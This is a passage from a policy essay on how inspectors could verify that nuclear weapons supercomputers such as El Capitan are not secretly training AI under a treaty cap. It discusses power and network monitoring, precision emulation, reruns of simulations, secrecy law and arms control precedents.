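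### Power meters and network taps

A good meter could easily register one percent of El Capitan's power, about 300 kilowatts, but the total might hardly change if that share of the chips were diverted from physics to training, because they would have been using power anyway. Inspectors would have to recognise training from how its power use rises and falls. A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times, and the chips often draw less power while they exchange results.

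*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models how that pattern would appear at a single meter for a whole site. The meter measures a fixed overhead plus the power drawn by the AI work, with some noise. In the model, the power supplies and any energy storage between the chips and the meter pass the pattern on unchanged, but a weapons laboratory could install batteries to smooth it out. A physics code also repeats a time step, so it would produce its own rhythm, which could mask the training.

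Inspectors could measure the current closer to each chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings of NVIDIA H200 chips doing AI and non-AI work, including some with training hidden inside ordinary use of a finished model. Researchers would need similar recordings of AMD's chips running weapons codes, which outsiders are not allowed to run. Detailed measurements could also reveal secrets. Attackers have recovered encryption keys by closely measuring a chip's power use, so Livermore would have reason to worry about what an inspector could learn from El Capitan's power use.

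Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors estimate how many operations the chips could have performed and check that the declared jobs account for all of them. The check works best if inspectors know how efficiently the jobs run. Large AI training runs commonly reach about half of a chip's theoretical maximum, but the weapons codes of the early 2000s reached between 0.5 and 15 percent. Inspectors who assumed 50 percent would accuse an honest laboratory of hiding most of its work. If they accepted a claim of 5 percent, the laboratory could secretly run its weapons codes at 10 percent on half the chips and train AI on the other half.

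Network traffic might be more revealing. In a weapons code, each chip mainly swaps values with the chips handling neighbouring blocks of the warhead, whereas in training, all the chips in the run usually exchange large quantities of averaged results. A device could often distinguish these patterns by counting how much data passed between each pair of nodes, without reading the data. But the counts might still show how finely the laboratory had divided a warhead and how many time steps it had calculated. A laboratory could also cheat by adding dummy traffic, though this would slow its work.

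*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking, in a way both sides could trust. The recordings could help show that the cluster ran the declared work, but someone would still have to decide whether that work was allowed. At Livermore, the recordings would contain weapon data and could not leave the building.

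Harack and colleagues warn against relying on controls inside the chips, because they assume that a capable state with unrestricted physical access to its hardware can defeat any such control. They see value in combining methods. If a cheat has a 20 percent chance of escaping one check and a 5 percent chance of escaping another, the chance of escaping both is 1 percent, provided the checks are independent. They might not be, since a laboratory that controlled both the power supply and the network might find one trick that worked on both checks.

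Staff could also expose a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that staff regularly visit a building the inspectors control, so that nobody could tell which visitor had reported something. They note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees. But a small team could adapt an existing model on 445 chips, and weapons scientists can go to prison for giving secrets to foreigners. Harack and colleagues doubt that whistleblower programmes would work for militaries or secret government projects.

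### Why numerical precision is a weakening marker

The MIRI draft's idea of restricting numerical precision relies on physics and AI using different kinds of arithmetic. That difference is smaller on newer chips, which can produce 64-bit results with the low-precision units built for AI.

NVIDIA has moved its chips towards AI. An H100 is about 15 times faster in 16-bit arithmetic than in 64-bit arithmetic. For the Rubin, the ratio is about 120, and NVIDIA rates its 64-bit speed at only 33 trillion operations a second, half the H100's figure. But *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA also claims 200 trillion operations a second for 64-bit matrix multiplication on the Rubin, using emulation.

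Emulation works like long multiplication. A 64-bit number holds about 16 decimal digits, but an 8-bit unit can handle only two or three. The Ozaki method therefore splits each matrix into slices, with the leading digits of every number in the first slice, the next few digits in the second, and so on. The low-precision units multiply the slices exactly, and software shifts the results into place and adds them. With 8-bit integers, each matrix needs seven or eight slices, so multiplying two matrices takes up to 64 separate multiplications of slices.

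A newer version needs only 15 or 16 multiplications. The software scales the numbers up to integers, divides each by 15 or 16 divisors and keeps the remainders. The chip multiplies the remainders for each divisor separately, and the software reconstructs the full answer from the results.

Świrydowicz and colleagues tested the newer version on three current chips. Emulation was up to 80 times faster than the ordinary method on NVIDIA's GB300, which has very little 64-bit hardware, and nearly five times faster on NVIDIA's B200. The gains came only with large matrices, and emulation could triple the memory needed.

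A physicist might use emulation without asking for it. NVIDIA describes a software library that automatically chooses whichever method is faster. In *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*, Mukunoki (2025) multiplied 64-bit matrices without using any of the chip's 64-bit instructions. So if inspectors found El Capitan's successor using its low-precision units heavily, the laboratory could say the work was physics. Locking those units would also slow a Rubin's 64-bit matrix multiplication from 200 trillion operations a second to 33 trillion.

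That loss might matter little to a weapons code, which does many other kinds of calculation. Świrydowicz and colleagues examined 11 test programs, several of which resemble the parts of a weapons code that simulate the flow of compressed materials and the movement of neutrons. Matrix multiplication dominated only one of the 11, a benchmark based on Linpack. They estimate that emulation suits less than a tenth of scientific computing. They all work for AMD, which is promoting a chip with strong 64-bit hardware, the MI430X, as an alternative to NVIDIA's. But they also criticise another AMD chip, the MI455X, for having even less 64-bit speed than the Rubin.

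If they are right, precision could still help inspectors. Heavy use of low-precision units would be unusual for most physics codes, and a laboratory would lose little by giving those units up if it bought chips with strong 64-bit hardware. Baker and colleagues go further and suggest running non-AI work on ordinary processors, and LineShine topped the speed ranking without graphics processors. A treaty could offer the easiest terms to machines that are good at physics and poor at AI. However, the National Nuclear Security Administration has chosen Rubin for Mission and Vision, and locking the low-precision units in those machines would remove much of the AI capacity that Los Alamos wants.

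### Rerunning part of a simulation

Inspectors could check a declared job by repeating some of it. Baker and colleagues suggest adapting a method for checking AI training, in which the developer saves the model at intervals and a verifier reruns a few stretches between saves. A weapons laboratory could save its simulation in the same way and deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each saved state. The inspectors would pick a stretch at random for a sealed computer to rerun, and would see only whether the fingerprints matched.

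The sealed computer would have to be large, because the biggest calculation the laboratories described to the National Academies needed about 600 terabytes of memory, as much as about 4,700 of El Capitan's chips hold. Both sides would also need to trust it, and Livermore is unlikely to load an American weapons code onto a machine that Chinese engineers have examined closely enough to trust.

Even an honest rerun might not exactly reproduce the original results. Świrydowicz and colleagues multiplied the same matrices on three kinds of chip and found that ordinary 64-bit arithmetic gave slightly different answers, with larger differences for more sensitive matrices. A simulated explosion can amplify small differences at each step. Inspectors would therefore need to rerun short stretches on identical hardware or accept answers that were close. Emulation would help because the emulated results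 were the same on all three chips, but it would apply only to the matrix multiplications.

A match would show that the declared program had run, but not that it was a physics program. A laboratory could hide a training run inside a very long weapons code. Someone would have to read the code or trust software to search it, and Livermore would want to know what the software searched for. Harack and colleagues consider a similar problem with secret AI programs. They expect the two sides to go back and forth over which tests are acceptable, and are unsure how this would end.

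### Secrecy law and the remains of Sierra

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data about weapon design is secret from the moment anyone creates it, and the government can share it with another country only under a specific agreement. The United States has such an agreement with Britain but not with China. An AI treaty that let Chinese inspectors see a weapons code would therefore need new legislation as well as the Senate's consent, and senators would probably object to that disclosure more than to the cap.

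The NPT would not bar a Chinese inspector from seeing American weapons code, because China already has nuclear weapons, but it would be a problem for an international team that included people from states without them, such as Brazil and Germany. Negotiators could limit the team to people from nuclear-armed states, but the other parties would then have to trust those states' account of what the weapons computers were doing.

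Neither law prevents a government from declaring its electricity use. Baker and colleagues suggest copying an IAEA practice for the meters. Inspectors would read them on site under the owner's supervision, and the owner could take apart a random sample to check for hidden functions.

Old machines would need inspection too. Livermore, for example, shut down Sierra, El Capitan's predecessor, in October 2025 after about seven years of classified simulations. NVIDIA and IBM no longer made its chips, so the laboratory could not have replaced broken ones. According to SlashGear, citing Wired, staff removed the batteries by hand, shredded the circuit boards and processors, and ground the flash memory to powder.

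Sierra had 17,280 NVIDIA V100 chips. In 16-bit speed, they were equivalent to about 2,200 H100s, well over 100 times the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring. Under the draft's rules, they would all count as working chips until inspectors had watched them being destroyed.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 suggests a way to do this. American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's missiles being destroyed, but the owner could first remove the nuclear device and the guidance system. A laboratory could similarly remove the flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, and grind it up in private. Inspectors would then check the serial numbers on the processors and watch them being shredded. Livermore also shreds its processors for security, so it would want to be sure they held nothing an inspector could recover. This seems easier to arrange than most of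 what a treaty would require of a weapons laboratory, because the inspectors would not need to know what the machine had calculated.

### Inspecting other secret sites

Specialists often cite the IAEA as a model for checking an AI agreement. Krawec (2026) reviews the agency's methods one by one in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* to see which might guide AI inspections. But the IAEA mostly inspects civilian facilities. Three arms control arrangements came closer to the problem of inspecting a weapons laboratory, because the host in each had military secrets to protect.

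Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors watched the exits of a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia from 1988 to 2001, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a rocket plant in Magna, Utah. Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and still made the legal SS-25, which had a similar-looking first stage. The inspectors did not need to enter the plant. They could check any vehicle big enough to hold a banned missile, and later used an X-ray machine to examine missiles inside their canisters. Together with other inspections, this gave both governments good evidence that the plants were no longer sending out banned missiles. The treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a different missile that violated it.

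Inspectors could monitor chips at a gate, as long as the gate was at the computer hall. Thousands of people pass through Livermore's main entrances, and any of them could carry a chip in a bag. Few people would need to enter the hall, and inspectors could check every delivery of equipment there. But they could not stop a finished AI model from leaving. A model with 120 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 60 gigabytes and fits on a memory card. Monitoring the gate would help inspectors enforce a limit on chips, but they would not learn from it how the chips had been used.

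The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows inspections of suspected sites at short notice under rules known as managed access. The host government may cover equipment, remove papers, limit chemical tests to showing whether banned substances are present, and let inspectors choose a sample of rooms instead of seeing them all. If the host withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way. These rules persuaded governments with large military and chemical industries to accept a right of inspection almost anywhere. Countries have practised such inspections, but none is known to have demanded a real one, so the rules remain untested against a government with something to hide.

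These rules would work for counting El Capitan's racks and cables. Livermore has let a journalist see the machine up close, and Harack and colleagues think a person walking past AI hardware learns little that is secret. They worry more about what is nearby, and urge governments not to put AI computers at sites that develop or maintain advanced weapons. El Capitan is already at such a site, so inspectors would need a separate entrance or a covered route.

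Managed access would be much less useful for checking what the machine was running. The convention's list of protective measures lets the host log off its computers and cover them. A chemical inspector can still test a sample from a pipe, but an AI inspector needs to examine the computer itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as ready to use now but notes that it is labour-intensive and can't be continuous. Between monthly visits, 10 percent of El Capitan's capacity could pass 10^24 FLOP four times.

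The Trilateral Initiative came closest to solving the problem of secrets. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began working out how the agency could inspect plutonium from dismantled warheads without learning its shape or exact composition. Their answer was an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows only an agreed result. Instruments would measure the radiation from a sealed container, and a shielded computer would turn on a green or red light. A green light meant that the container held more than an agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium.

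Scientists demonstrated working prototypes and lawyers drafted a model agreement, but the initiative ended in 2002 without putting any plutonium under inspection. Part of the difficulty was assuring the host that the device leaked nothing and the inspectors that the host had not rigged the light.

An information barrier for El Capitan might read power and network traffic measurements and turn on a green light if they showed no sign of training. Detecting training would be harder than detecting weapons-grade plutonium, whose physical properties a cheat can't change. Training has no fixed signature, so programmers could keep adjusting it until it passed the check.

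The device could instead compare each job with a stored recording of a known weapons code. Researchers call such a recording a template, and have studied templates for identifying warheads. The inspectors would need to know that the original recording was of a real weapons code with no AI training hidden in it. They would also need new recordings whenever the laboratory changed its codes, which it does often.

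Specialists disagree about how much verification tools could achieve. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing governments to expose their secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where he works, acknowledges in an article that a scheme suitable for road traffic data might be impractical for state secrets. Harack and colleagues think several years of serious effort could make rules for AI data centres verifiable, even for sensitive military uses. Nuclear weapons codes pose a further problem because they are secret programs that have nothing to do with AI, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a way to check one.

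An exemption for a machine like El Capitan would be compatible with a training limit around 10^26 FLOP if outside monitoring could reliably detect a diversion of 10 to 15 percent. Existing methods might achieve that, though no published test shows that they can. With a limit of 10^24, inspectors would have to detect a diversion of a fraction of a percent. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to chips at first, but they would be least likely to get it at a weapons laboratory.

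### Relabelling and growth

An exemption would give governments a reason to relabel other computers, for example by claiming that a commercial data centre was doing stockpile work. The American laboratories will soon be able to make such a claim truthfully, since they want to use cloud services for weapon design. If the exemption covered a purpose, such as maintaining nuclear weapons, each government would decide for itself which computers qualified. Negotiators could limit relabelling by exempting named machines and listing their chips by serial number.

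Named machines wear out, however, and their replacements will be faster. The speed of the American weapons computers has doubled about every 16 months since 1996. If El Capitan's successors kept that pace in AI arithmetic, the largest would be 13 times faster than El Capitan in five years. One percent of its capacity could then perform 10^26 FLOP in about 16 months, compared with 18 years for one percent of El Capitan's, so monitoring that was good enough for El Capitan would no longer be adequate.

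A ceiling would prevent this, but governments would argue over where to set it. If every nuclear-armed country could have a machine as large as El Capitan, France could increase its weapons computing more than tenfold, and North Korea could claim the right to a large computer that other countries might be unable to inspect. If each country's ceiling matched what it already had, the treaty would make the American lead permanent, and Russia and China would have to reveal how much weapons computing they own.

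### Countries without nuclear weapons

Germany uses its JUPITER supercomputer, which has about 24,000 NVIDIA chips roughly as fast as H100s, for civilian science and AI. Under a cap that exempted weapons computers, inspectors could examine JUPITER's jobs but not those of El Capitan, a US weapons computer nearly twice its size. Germany would accept closer inspection than the United States because it had kept its promise not to build nuclear weapons.

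West Germany and Japan had a similar complaint during the NPT negotiations in the 1960s. They feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets while American companies escaped. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect American nuclear facilities too, except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer. The IAEA has since inspected only a few American facilities, but the offers helped bring West Germany and Japan into the treaty.

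The United States could make the same kind of offer under an AI cap by opening its commercial data centres and civilian supercomputers to inspectors, but not its weapons laboratories. This would open far more to inspection than Johnson's offer did, because American companies own so many of the world's AI chips. But Germany could accept an uninspected weapons laboratory in 1967 because everyone already knew that the United States had the bomb. Under an AI cap, the exempt laboratory could be building AI that Germany had agreed not to build.
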